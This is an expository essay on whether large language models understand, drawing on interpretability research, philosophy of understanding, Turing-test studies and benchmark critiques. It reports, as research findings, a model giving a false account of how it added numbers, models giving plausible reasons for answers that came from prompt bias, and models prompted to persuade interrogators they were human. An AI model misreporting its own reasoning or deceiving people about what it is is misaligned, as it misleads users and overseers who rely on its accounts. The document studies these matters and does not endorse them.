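Anthropic researchers investigated one such explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it answers straight away. Two pathways run at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other deals only with the last digits and has learned that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither pathway could produce the answer alone, but together they can. If the estimate limits the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

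When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its output was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school and it gives the correct sum, but the model had used a different one.

The explanation therefore fails Lindsey's accuracy criterion as a report of what happened inside the model. It probably fails the grounding criterion too, because the model could have given the same explanation whatever procedure it had used. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying that people wrote for each other, but none of Claude's internal workings. The model had to develop its own procedure for getting sums right, and it could do so without learning to describe that procedure.

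A model that gives a false explanation of this kind may still understand addition. People who are quick at arithmetic may also use shortcuts and then describe the school method, and the people who chose the stockings were wrong about their reasons too. The model's explanation is evidence that it knows how carrying works. If it writes out the steps before answering, it may even use carrying, since the digits it has written become part of its input. But written reasoning can be unreliable too. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models sometimes gave plausible reasons for answers that had come from a bias in the prompt.

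The mismatch weakens a common inference from explanation to understanding. A pupil who clearly explains carrying in addition can usually add other numbers and spot mistakes in someone else's sum. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference works for people because their abilities tend to go together. A language model's outputs come from many mechanisms working in parallel, some much more reliable than others, so the ones that produce a good explanation may have contributed little to the answer. A model may also use a sound procedure but explain it poorly.

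A doctor who asks a model why it ruled out a disease may get a medically sound reason. This shows that the model can produce the reason, which is useful if she had not thought of it herself. To find out whether the reason affected the diagnosis, she could start a new conversation, change the test result it mentions, and see whether the model still rules out the disease.

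## What understanding is said to add

A doctor might establish that a model's stated reason affected its diagnosis and still wonder whether the model understands the disease. People raise the same doubt about each other. A pupil whose teacher has told her that the Moon causes the tides knows why the sea rises and falls. But she may not know why it usually does so twice a day, or why the largest tides follow a full or new moon. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives a similar example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how wiring could start one.

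The tide station has far more information than the pupil, and it learns from its records and tracks its errors. Most people would say that it understands tides no better than she does, so more information, learning and error tracking would probably not give her the understanding she lacks.

### From knowing why to understanding why

According to the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, she does not grasp the connections between pieces of information. She has only one piece, whereas someone who understands tides sees how the positions of the Moon and the Sun affect the height of the water. Stephen Grimm emphasizes dependence. In his view, understanding why the water is high now rather than low means grasping what that difference depends on.

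Catherine Elgin agrees that understanding involves a whole body of information but denies that every part must be true. Teachers often explain tides by imagining an Earth covered by an ocean of even depth. No such ocean exists, but the picture correctly shows why many coasts get two high tides a day. Kvanvig is stricter and requires at least the central claims to be true.

All three speak of "grasping" connections. Alison Hills (2016) explains how this differs from believing that the connections exist by listing six abilities. Someone who understands why a new moon brings large tides can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer from a new moon that a large tide is due, and when she sees a large tide she can say what caused it. She can also do both in similar cases that nobody has shown her, such as a planet with two moons. The pupil can do almost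 none of this, although her beliefs are true.

Some philosophers reply that these abilities are just what it takes to know a good explanation, and that the pupil may know only a very sketchy one. Hills can answer that a teacher can pass on a fact in a sentence, but not an ability. The dispute makes little difference for machines, because both sides would look for the same abilities.

According to Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them. They show that it is intelligible by recognizing its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone used to working with the theory of tides can see at once why the Sun raises smaller tides than the Moon, even though it pulls on the Earth about 180 times as hard. Tides come from differences in pull across the Earth, and the Sun is so far away that its pull hardly differs from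 one side to the other. Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientist's skills as well as on the theory.

*Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) ties understanding to action. On this account, a person understands why something happens only if she has a representation of a successful explanation and can use it to form rational intentions in a wide range of conditions. For example, a harbour master who understood the local tides could use that understanding to decide whether to dredge.

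On most of these accounts, one person can understand something better than another. Wei's logic for such comparisons starts from the idea that ordinary understanding needs explanations at two levels. A person who knows why φ is true knows that t₁ explains φ, written t₁ : φ. A person who understands why φ is true also has an explanation, t₂, of why t₁ explains φ, written t₂ : (t₁ : φ). For example, the alignment of the Sun and Moon explains the large tide, and alignment matters because their effects add up when they are in line. Further levels represent stricter standards, such as an astrophysicist's. Wei leaves open what makes one standard stricter than another, so the logic can be used to state that a model understands less than a physicist, but not to determine whether that is true.

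### If the Moon were twice as far away

James Woodward holds that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Michael Strevens adds that it should include only the factors that make a difference, so an explanation of the tides includes the Moon's mass but not its colour. On such accounts, someone who understands the tides can say what would happen to them if the Moon were twice as far away.

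The station's fitted program can't. It forecasts the height of the water, h, at time t by adding up a few dozen regular rhythms:

h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt + φᵢ)

The program takes the speed of each rhythm, ωᵢ, from astronomy, and takes the average level, h₀, and each rhythm's size, Aᵢ, and timing, φᵢ, from old records. The Moon's distance isn't in the formula, so the program would keep forecasting today's tides even if that distance changed.

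Engineers could add the Moon's distance as an input. It varies between about 363,000 and 405,000 kilometres in a typical month, and the tides vary with it, so the records contain some evidence of its effect. A straight line fitted to that evidence would work well within that range. But at twice the average distance, the line would give a lunar tide about minus two times its present size, which is meaningless.

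A model of tidal force starts from gravity. The Moon pulls each kilogram of the Earth with a force of GM/d², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Moon's mass and d its distance. The side of the Earth facing the Moon is closer to it than the Earth's centre by the Earth's radius, r, so the Moon pulls that side harder. The difference is

GM/(d − r)² − GM/d² ≈ 2GMr/d³

The tidal force therefore falls with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2³, or 8, so the lunar tide would drop to about one eighth of its present size. A harbour's shape can magnify the tide several times, but it would magnify the weaker tide by nearly the same factor.

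One can also use the model to answer related questions. The Sun's tide is about 0.46 times the size of the Moon's today and would not change. So the largest tides, when the two add up, would fall from 1.46 to about 0.59 times the Moon's present tide, or 40% of their present height. If the Moon stayed where it is but had twice the mass, its tide would double.

A cleverer statistical program might discover the cube relationship from the records and correctly answer the question about distance. But it couldn't answer the question about mass, because the Moon's mass has never varied, so no record could show its effect. Several hypothetical questions that vary different factors are therefore a much better test than a single question.

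Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression. A person understands something better if she has a more compact representation that still yields useful information about it. By this standard, even the fitted program understands a little. The station takes 87,600 readings a year, and a forecast that uses 37 rhythms replaces them with 37 sizes and 37 timings. The law of tidal force is much shorter and applies to every planet with a moon, although it needs local measurements to predict the water's height in a particular harbour. File-compression software can also shrink tide tables, but it can only reproduce them, whereas Wilkenfeld requires a representation that generates useful information.

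The table applies these accounts to the fitted program and to one that calculates tidal force.

| Account | What it adds | Fitted program | Tidal-force program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig, Grimm and Elgin | Grasp of how things connect or depend on each other | Very little, since it connects heights only with times | Yes, if calculating with the connections counts as grasping them |
| Hills | Abilities to follow, give and extend explanations | No | Some of the inferences, none of the explaining |
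| de Regt | Skill in seeing a theory's consequences without exact calculation | No | No, because it only calculates |
| Woodward and Strevens | Grasp of what would happen under changes | No | Yes, for the factors in its formula |
| Wilkenfeld | A compact representation that yields useful information | To a small degree | To a greater degree |

A student could also memorise the formula, put in 2d, and answer "one eighth" without knowing where the cube comes from. She would fail at least one test on Hills's list, because she couldn't explain her answer. Some philosophers think that even a program that passed every test on the list would lack something.

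### A stake in getting it right

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers don't give a damn. He meant this as a point about understanding as well as feelings. In later essays he argued that people can think about objects only because they hold themselves to standards that those objects can fail to meet. For example, scientists who get a result that their theory rules out can't ignore it. They have to check the measurement, then their methods, and may eventually have to give up the theory.

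Brian Cantwell Smith took a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which separates reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation with representations, and he thought AI systems, including neural networks, did nothing more. Judgment requires a thinker to treat her representations as answerable to the world and to care about the difference between how things seem and how they are. Krzanowski and Polak build on his work in *The meta-ontology of AI systems with human-level intelligence* (2022). They argue that the test of truth for the AI systems they discuss is operational success rather than coherence with theories.

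When weed blocks the gauge, the forecasting program keeps calculating from the wrong reading, but a harbour master who looks out of the window sees water over the quay and disregards the gauge. An engineer could add a module that compares the gauge with one in the next harbour and raises an alarm when they disagree. Cantwell Smith would say that the module compares two numbers without understanding that either is about the sea.

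It is then hard to say what the harbour master does that a longer list of checks would not do. Plausibly, no list would be long enough. She might distrust the gauge because a boat is floating where the reading indicates mud, or because the man who services it has been ill, without anyone having told her in advance that these things mattered. This makes her more flexible than the station, but a machine could also have such flexibility to a greater or lesser extent.

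If caring means more than being ready to correct oneself, the requirement seems too strong, since an oceanographer who has grown bored with tides still understands them. Haugeland could reply that he meant a commitment, not a mood, and that the bored oceanographer would still withdraw a claim if shown it was wrong. But if readiness to correct oneself is all he means by commitment, nothing he said rules out a machine having it. Training alone doesn't supply it, because a penalty for wrong predictions changes a network's weights without making the network prefer to be right.

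### Taking premises as support

In "What Is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian argued that to infer something, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He contrasted this with a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

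To meet this condition, a language model would have to treat the premise as a reason for its conclusion. Writing "therefore" between two sentences is not enough. It is also not enough for the conclusion to change when somebody changes the premise, because the depressive's gloomy thought also depends on the cheerful one.

In 1895, Lewis Carroll described an obstacle to any such requirement. Suppose a woman believes that it rained and that rain makes the streets wet. If she also needs to believe that these premises support "the streets are wet", that belief looks like another premise. She would then need to believe that all three support the conclusion, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, Boghossian denied that taking premises as support is simply a further belief. He explained it as following a rule of inference, and accepted that he might have to treat rule-following as basic. But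 Kripke found it hard to identify rule-following even in people, so Boghossian's account gives us no way to test the claim that the model lacks it.

Small children are another difficulty for Boghossian's condition. A three-year-old who hears the biscuit tin open and runs to the kitchen seems to have inferred that there are biscuits, though she probably has no concept of support. Boghossian can say that his condition covers only deliberate, reflective reasoning. In that case, a machine could fail to meet the condition and still understand as much as the child does.

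### Does understanding need consciousness?

Searle later gave a more general reason to deny that present machines understand anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that only a being capable of conscious thought can have states that are about anything. Someone may want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same stuff, because she thinks of it in one way and not the other. Searle claimed that no facts about her neurons or behaviour determine which way she thinks of it, but that her conscious thoughts about water do. He held that her unconscious beliefs have content because they could become conscious, as when she wakes up and remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

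The claim about behaviour is doubtful. A thirsty woman who has never heard of H₂O will ignore a bottle with that label and pick up one marked "water", so how she thinks of water affects what she does. Searle would reply that her behaviour is only evidence of how she thinks of it. His opponents see the behaviour as part of thinking of it that way.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies out Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. An Egyptologist could read the copy, but it means nothing to the copyist, even though he is fully conscious and is doing what he set out to do. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model would not automatically mean anything by its words. It would also need what he calls epistemic commitment, which involves having beliefs that can be right or wrong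 for the model itself.

His argument doesn't contradict Searle's, because consciousness could be necessary for meaning without being sufficient. The man in Searle's Chinese room is also conscious but understands no Chinese. Krzanowski's example also supports less than he concludes from it. The copyist can't read the hieroglyphs, but he has other thoughts with content, such as that his pen is running dry. To show that consciousness doesn't guarantee any content, we would need a conscious being with no such thoughts.

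Krzanowski admits that the right functional organisation might produce commitment, but he thinks current language models lack any mechanism for it. He points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would also write fluently, which is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence of meaning. But we can infer little from such a model about what a model learns from text that makes sense, just as we could infer little about other children from a child who grew up hearing only nonsense.

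In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi reject Searle's requirement. They distinguish structural meaning, the network of relations that connects concepts, from the experience of meaning, and argue that language models operate with structural meaning. They agree with Searle that his original room understands nothing, but only because its primitive rule book contains no model of how meanings are related.

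One of their examples is the mathematical notion of a group, which goes back to Évariste Galois. Once mathematicians had defined it, it had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. This shows that there was something to understand before anyone was conscious of it, but not that something unconscious could understand it.

Their example of ordinary speech is better. People often find that a sentence has formed before they have consciously chosen the words, and the words still fit the subject. Much of using words with understanding therefore seems to happen outside awareness. Searle could say that it happens in a person who can become aware of what she means, but he would have to explain what that ability contributes while the sentence is forming.

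Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also appeal to research that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how concepts combine, and they report similar patterns in human language and in text from language models. But a printed book, which understands nothing, would contain the same patterns as its author's manuscript. The patterns might show that meaning has shaped a text without showing that the system that produced it understands.

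### Features, connections and circuits

Beckmann and Queloz set aside consciousness and stakes, and start from the view that understanding means seeing connections. They describe three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of internal structure.

Conceptual understanding depends on features. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input names it, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. The feature connects many appearances of one thing, which is part of what a concept does for a person.

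State-of-the-world understanding depends on connections between features. If the weights make the bridge feature activate the San Francisco feature, the model has stored the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Some models also update such information as a situation changes, for example by tracking the pieces in a board game.

Principled understanding depends on circuits that replace many separate facts with a procedure that produces them all. The small network that learned to add hours on a 113-hour clock has such a circuit. For the tides, the three tiers might correspond to having the concept of a high tide, knowing that high tides follow the Moon, and having a procedure that works out the tide for any moon.

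Beckmann and Queloz argue that the clock-face circuit satisfies most of the conditions epistemologists have proposed for understanding. It relies on true facts of geometry, unifies thousands of sums, compresses them, and extends to sums the network was not trained on. Their argument is convincing for Wilkenfeld's account but much less so for Hills's, because the network can only output a number and can't follow or give an explanation. Like the tidal-force program, it works in accordance with a principle but can't offer that principle as a reason for anything.

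They call such understanding "crystallised" because it is fixed when training ends, and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to discover a new principle during a task. They judged language models weaker at fluid understanding, but the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 makes that judgement less certain.

### Depth and hold

The tiers describe what a model contains, but a model may contain a good circuit without using it to answer. In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose a definition that also covers what the model uses. A model understands its task in a particular case, they say, if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output.

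Circuitry is "sound" to the extent that its states correspond, approximately and not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter for the task and to how those parts depend on one another. It must also use this correspondence to get reliable results over a stated range of cases. It may combine several rough methods that are accurate only together, as when Claude added 36 and 59, and it need not be the same every time.

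Suppose engineers install the tidal-force model at the station beside the old program, and write software to combine the two forecasts. The station now has a sound model but could still give bad forecasts. The software might never run the new model, might give it the Moon's distance in miles instead of kilometres, or might run it correctly but give the old program's forecast more weight. Or the forecast might be due before the calculation has finished. Queloz and Beckmann describe all four problems in language models, where good circuitry can go unused, work from a faulty version of the case, be outweighed by cruder mechanisms, or have too few steps to reach an answer.

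They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is, and hold is how reliably it is activated when it should be and controls the output. The upgraded station with bad software has deep understanding with a weak hold, whereas the old program alone has shallow understanding with a firm hold. Both would get some questions right and others wrong, so their scores might look alike, but they need different repairs. A language model without sound circuitry needs more pre-training. If the circuitry is there but cruder mechanisms override it, post-training may be enough.

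The definition is easy to satisfy on narrow tasks. A pocket calculator has states that correspond to numbers, operates on them correctly and displays the result, so it would seem to understand addition. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this and say that the calculator's understanding covers very little. They say they are adapting the concept to AI, and don't claim to describe what people have always meant by the word. They also leave the problem of content to others. Their account of soundness requires an "independently warranted interpretation" of the model's states, and a theory such as Dretske's or Millikan's would have to supply the warrant.

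### Can a doctor do without the concept?

Queloz and Beckmann defend their adapted concept with what they call the reintroduction argument, against people who want to describe AI models in purely mathematical or statistical terms. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help her, because it does that whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. If someone tells her that it only matches patterns, she needs to know whether the patterns follow the causes of the disease or just the words that doctors tend to use. The model's past score doesn't settle this either, since she can't identify similar cases.

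She therefore has to ask about the process that produced the answer. She can ask Woodward's question, whether the diagnosis would change if a cause of the disease changed. She can also ask whether the model would still be right if the case were new or the wording different, which would take abilities of the kind Hills and de Regt ask for. She might also ask whether its answers about symptoms, treatment and likely course fit together, which corresponds to Kvanvig's connections, or whether it has found a rule behind its examples, which corresponds to Wilkenfeld's compression. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones brings back the concept of understanding, whatever they call it.

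The doctor could sometimes avoid these questions by checking the answer directly. If a blood test can confirm the diagnosis by the afternoon, she can order one without forming a view about the model. A mathematician can accept a proof that a proof-checking program has verified, wherever the proof came from. The argument therefore applies only where checking is slow, expensive or impossible, as it is for many of the most important decisions.

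The deflationist's best answer is to accept the distinction but deny that it has anything to do with understanding. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a brass machine that predicted tides by adding up the motions of wheels and pulleys. The wheels turned at rates that matched the rhythms of the Moon and the Sun, and they controlled the curve that the machine drew. A harbour master deciding whether to trust next year's predictions could sensibly ask whether the gears had the right ratios and whether any had slipped. She would be asking whether the machine's internal structure was sound and controlled its output. Engineers ask such questions about bridges too, and neither they nor the harbour master need to suppose that the object understands anything.

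Queloz and Beckmann can reply that nobody would ask whether the machine's answers on different topics fit together, because it has only one topic. A language model has thousands, so the doctor's questions about it are much closer to those she would ask about a colleague. This is true, but the resemblance is weaker under their own definition, because each of a model's abilities has to be investigated separately. The doctor would normally expect a colleague who explains a disease well to diagnose it well too. If she can't expect this of a model, a deflationist can say that the model is only a well-made mechanism with a known range.

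The argument does show that more needs to be said about a model than that it multiplies matrices or predicts tokens. It doesn't show that the further facts amount to understanding, because people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the word "understanding" applies. Haugeland and Searle could accept everything the doctor discovered about the model's circuits and still deny that the model understood her patient's disease. She would have the same grounds for trusting the diagnosis either way.

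## Tests of behaviour

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model will usually look at its test results first, because they are much easier to get than a description of its circuits. Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss.

### The imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's place. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his standard was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The often-quoted figure of 70% correct identifications after five minutes comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing argued that if nobody could tell the machine from a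 person, we would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simpler version of the test in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. A judge can raise all these figures by calling every partner human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, prevented this by having each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at once and choose which was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds longer tests.

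The main trials involved 126 students and 158 online workers recruited through Prolific. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen and up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages. The models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt contained the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

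The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, over 1,023 games. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure should be about 50%.

| System | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
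| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. In later games that lasted 15 minutes, interrogators chose GPT-5 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing.

A machine that wins 73% of the time is not, strictly speaking, indistinguishable from a person, because someone who always bet against the interrogator would be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one person might regularly beat another. They suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, and that this idea will change as people get used to machines.

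The interrogators' methods support that reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected them to, in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style to justify their choice. Not knowing an answer was one of the better signs of a real person, because a machine would usually have known it. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because its replies seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

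The Turing test is a poor measure of understanding, because GPT-4o did no better on it than ELIZA, which can't discuss a medical case as GPT-4o can. GPT-4.5 was judged human 36% of the time, but this rose to 73% when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate, which hardly changed what it knew about anything else. In the UC San Diego press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

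Results also depend on the medium and the judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a speech test in which listeners judged no system human more than 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for human speakers. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a small test in Finland, in which interrogators gave the correct final verdict in 17 of 36 games, gave the wrong one in 16 and were undecided in three, although researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) used AI models as judges. When Google's Gemini imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus, Claude detected the imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Gemini's imitations fooled Ministral, a weaker model, nearly every time, however long the conversation.

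### A table of all possible conversations

A better interrogator would make the Turing test harder to pass, but Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect one could not make the test a definition of intelligence. His counterexample is Blockhead, a machine that finds its replies in a lookup table. To build the table, programmers would list every possible conversation up to a certain length and delete those in which the machine's side is not sensible. Each reply would depend on everything both sides had typed so far.

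Suppose that a conversation contains 100 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible sequences is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

Most possible 100-word conversations are gibberish. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build a lookup table of them all, and a five-minute conversation would need an even larger table because it runs to more than 100 words.

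The definition still fails, because if understanding simply is the ability to converse sensibly, then anything with that ability would understand, including a machine too big to exist. Similarly, defining a square as a shape with four equal sides would be wrong even if nobody had ever drawn a rhombus, which also has four equal sides.

The size of the lookup table in Block's example matters much more if we treat conversation only as evidence of understanding. No machine that anyone could build would pass a long, varied test by lookup alone, so a real machine that passes must produce its replies in some other way. Block's example doesn't show how likely this other way is to involve understanding. The programmers in the example also needed a good deal of understanding to decide which replies were sensible, and the table's replies are good because of it, just as a printed tide table gives good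 answers because the people who made it understood tides.

LLMs are not such tables, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they write things that nobody wrote before. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, which is too few to hold even one bit for each of the 8 trillion possible sequences of three words.

A more serious suspicion is that LLMs only interpolate. Millière and Buckner explain interpolation as making predictions about cases sufficiently similar to the training examples, whereas extrapolation concerns cases for which training offers little or no support. A model that could only interpolate might still impress an interrogator, because trillions of words of training text contain something close to almost any question the interrogator would think to ask. Interrogators have to choose their questions more carefully to find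 out what else the model can do.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. A pupil who has seen the exam paper in advance may do well without knowing any algebra, and one with a fever may do badly despite knowing it. Performance is evidence of competence, but other facts can outweigh it.

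A model can do well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. This can happen through contamination, when the test questions or very similar ones appear in its training text. The model can also use a shortcut, as the film-review classifier did with the actors' names. Both kinds of success tend to disappear when the questions are changed in ways that should not matter.

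A system can also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Listeners who recognised the speaking systems as machines might have been reacting to an unconvincing voice rather than to what the systems said. A model that receives "unhappiness" as three numbers has no direct access to its letters, so it may miscount the letter "p" and still know what unhappiness is.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people who test models often overlook causes of failure other than a lack of competence, and describe this as a form of anthropocentric bias. We readily excuse a pupil who does badly in a test because of a fever, since we know what fevers do. We are much slower to notice what gets in a model's way, such as an awkward question format or a limit on how much it can write. Another form of the bias is to deny that a model is competent merely because it succeeds by a different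 method from ours, for example to deny that it can add because it doesn't carry the 1. Queloz and Beckmann use Millière and Rathkopf's argument to criticise the assumption that a model with one ability also has the abilities that accompany it in a person.

A model's defenders could excuse any failure by blaming some obstacle, so each such claim should be tested by removing the obstacle and checking whether performance recovers. For example, if a model still couldn't use "unhappiness" correctly in a sentence, which doesn't require access to the word's letters, then limited access to them would not explain the failure.

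### What a pronoun refers to

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a more controlled alternative to Turing's test in 2011. It uses pairs of sentences like those that Terry Winograd had devised around 1970:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second it refers to the suitcase. Grammar does not determine this, but people work it out without effort because they know how objects fit inside each other. The sentences differ by one word, so a program that ignores that word, for example by always choosing the first noun, will get exactly one of them right. A program that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of getting both right.

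The test seemed very hard at first. In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models scored about 90%, close to the human level. By 2023 they had largely solved WinoGrande too, a harder collection of about 44,000 sentences. That year Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who had helped Levesque design the original test, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that this showed common sense.

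Levesque wanted sentences that nobody could solve by counting which words occur together, but this is difficult to guarantee. If "too big" occurs more often near "trophy" than near "suitcase" in written English, a program can choose the right answer from those counts, without any knowledge of how packing works. The original collection had also been on the internet for years, so models may have been trained on it. Paul Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two names throughout some sentences, which reversed the right answer, and found that the models of 2018 often failed to change their answers.

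A model that passes both sentences of a pair is not guessing or following a rule that ignores the crucial word. If it also passes when the names are swapped, this rules out some associations between words. Using new sentences makes memorised answers unlikely. The fact that machines passed the test is not enough reason to conclude that it never required understanding. If they relied on word associations, we should be able to find sentences on which those associations give the wrong answer.

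### Changing a familiar problem

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to school mathematics. They changed the names and numbers in word problems from a popular test, which left the reasoning the same. In another version they added a remark that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such remarks added, the accuracy of the worst-affected model fell by about 65%.

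A model that still succeeds with new numbers has not just memorised the old answer, but it might have memorised a procedure for problems that look like this one. Mentioning the kiwis' size tests whether that procedure depends on what the words describe, because it adds a number that is irrelevant to the answer. The failures are less conclusive than they look, because school problems seldom include irrelevant facts, and a child might also assume that the five small kiwis were there for a reason. We would need to give the same problems to people to know how much of the fall in performance is specific to models.

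In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students at letter puzzles such as "abcd becomes abce, so what does ijkl become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested people and models on puzzles that used a reordered alphabet, and showed both groups the new order. People did fairly well, but the models did much worse. This suggested that the models relied on the familiar alphabet and had no general concept of a next letter.

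Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the new puzzles also required the solver to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that models counted badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. This is good evidence that counting was the obstacle. They were now testing a model with a tool, but the model still had to work out what the tool should count.

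These results concern models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what present models get wrong. The method will stay useful for longer because anyone can write a new alphabet or a new irrelevant remark, whereas a fixed list of questions gets easier each time somebody publishes it.

### What, why and what if

Passing such tests shows that a model can solve a class of problems, but philosophers who write about understanding usually mean understanding of a subject, such as the tides. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), by Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Henk de Regt and colleagues, proposes a way to test this kind of understanding. It treats understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks and grades it by three kinds of question.

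"What" questions require only the right information, such as the time between high tides, which is about 12 hours and 25 minutes on many coasts. "Why" questions require the person or model to arrange information into an explanation. The Earth turns once in about 24 hours, but the Moon orbits in the same direction, so a harbour takes about 50 minutes longer to line up with the Moon again. The harbour has two high tides in those 24 hours and 50 minutes. "What if" questions require an inference about different circumstances. If the Moon orbited in the opposite direction, the harbour would line up with it sooner, and high tides would be only about 11 hours and 33 minutes apart.

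A correct answer to the "what" question shows little more than knowledge of the fact, which a tide table would supply. A good explanation shows more than isolated facts, but the system could have memorised it, since it is in many textbooks. The question about a backward Moon is harder to answer from memory. Even so, a system could answer one such question correctly using a memorised formula, as with the Moon's distance, and once a "what if" question is well known, its answer can soon be recalled like any other fact. Examiners therefore need several new "what if" questions.

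The scheme lets people and machines take the same test, and it allows for degrees of understanding. As a theory, it has the weakness that Block identified, because if understanding is the ability to answer such questions, then a large enough table of answers understands the tides. Barman and colleagues could reply that no such table will ever be tested, which is enough if the aim is to decide whom or what to consult.

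### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

An exam can include only a limited number of questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why so few questions can test understanding in people, and whether they can also do so in models.

A haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. People could misunderstand this rule in countless ways, but they actually misunderstand it in only a few. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 will define a haiku wrongly, write haikus wrongly and misjudge other people's, all in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

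Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. They take the set X of all statements and examples relevant to a concept, and define an interpretation as a function f that labels each one valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that, for any f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

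In other words, any person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one keystone question wrong. This guarantee depends on F_h, so a model that can misunderstand a concept in ways people never do might answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

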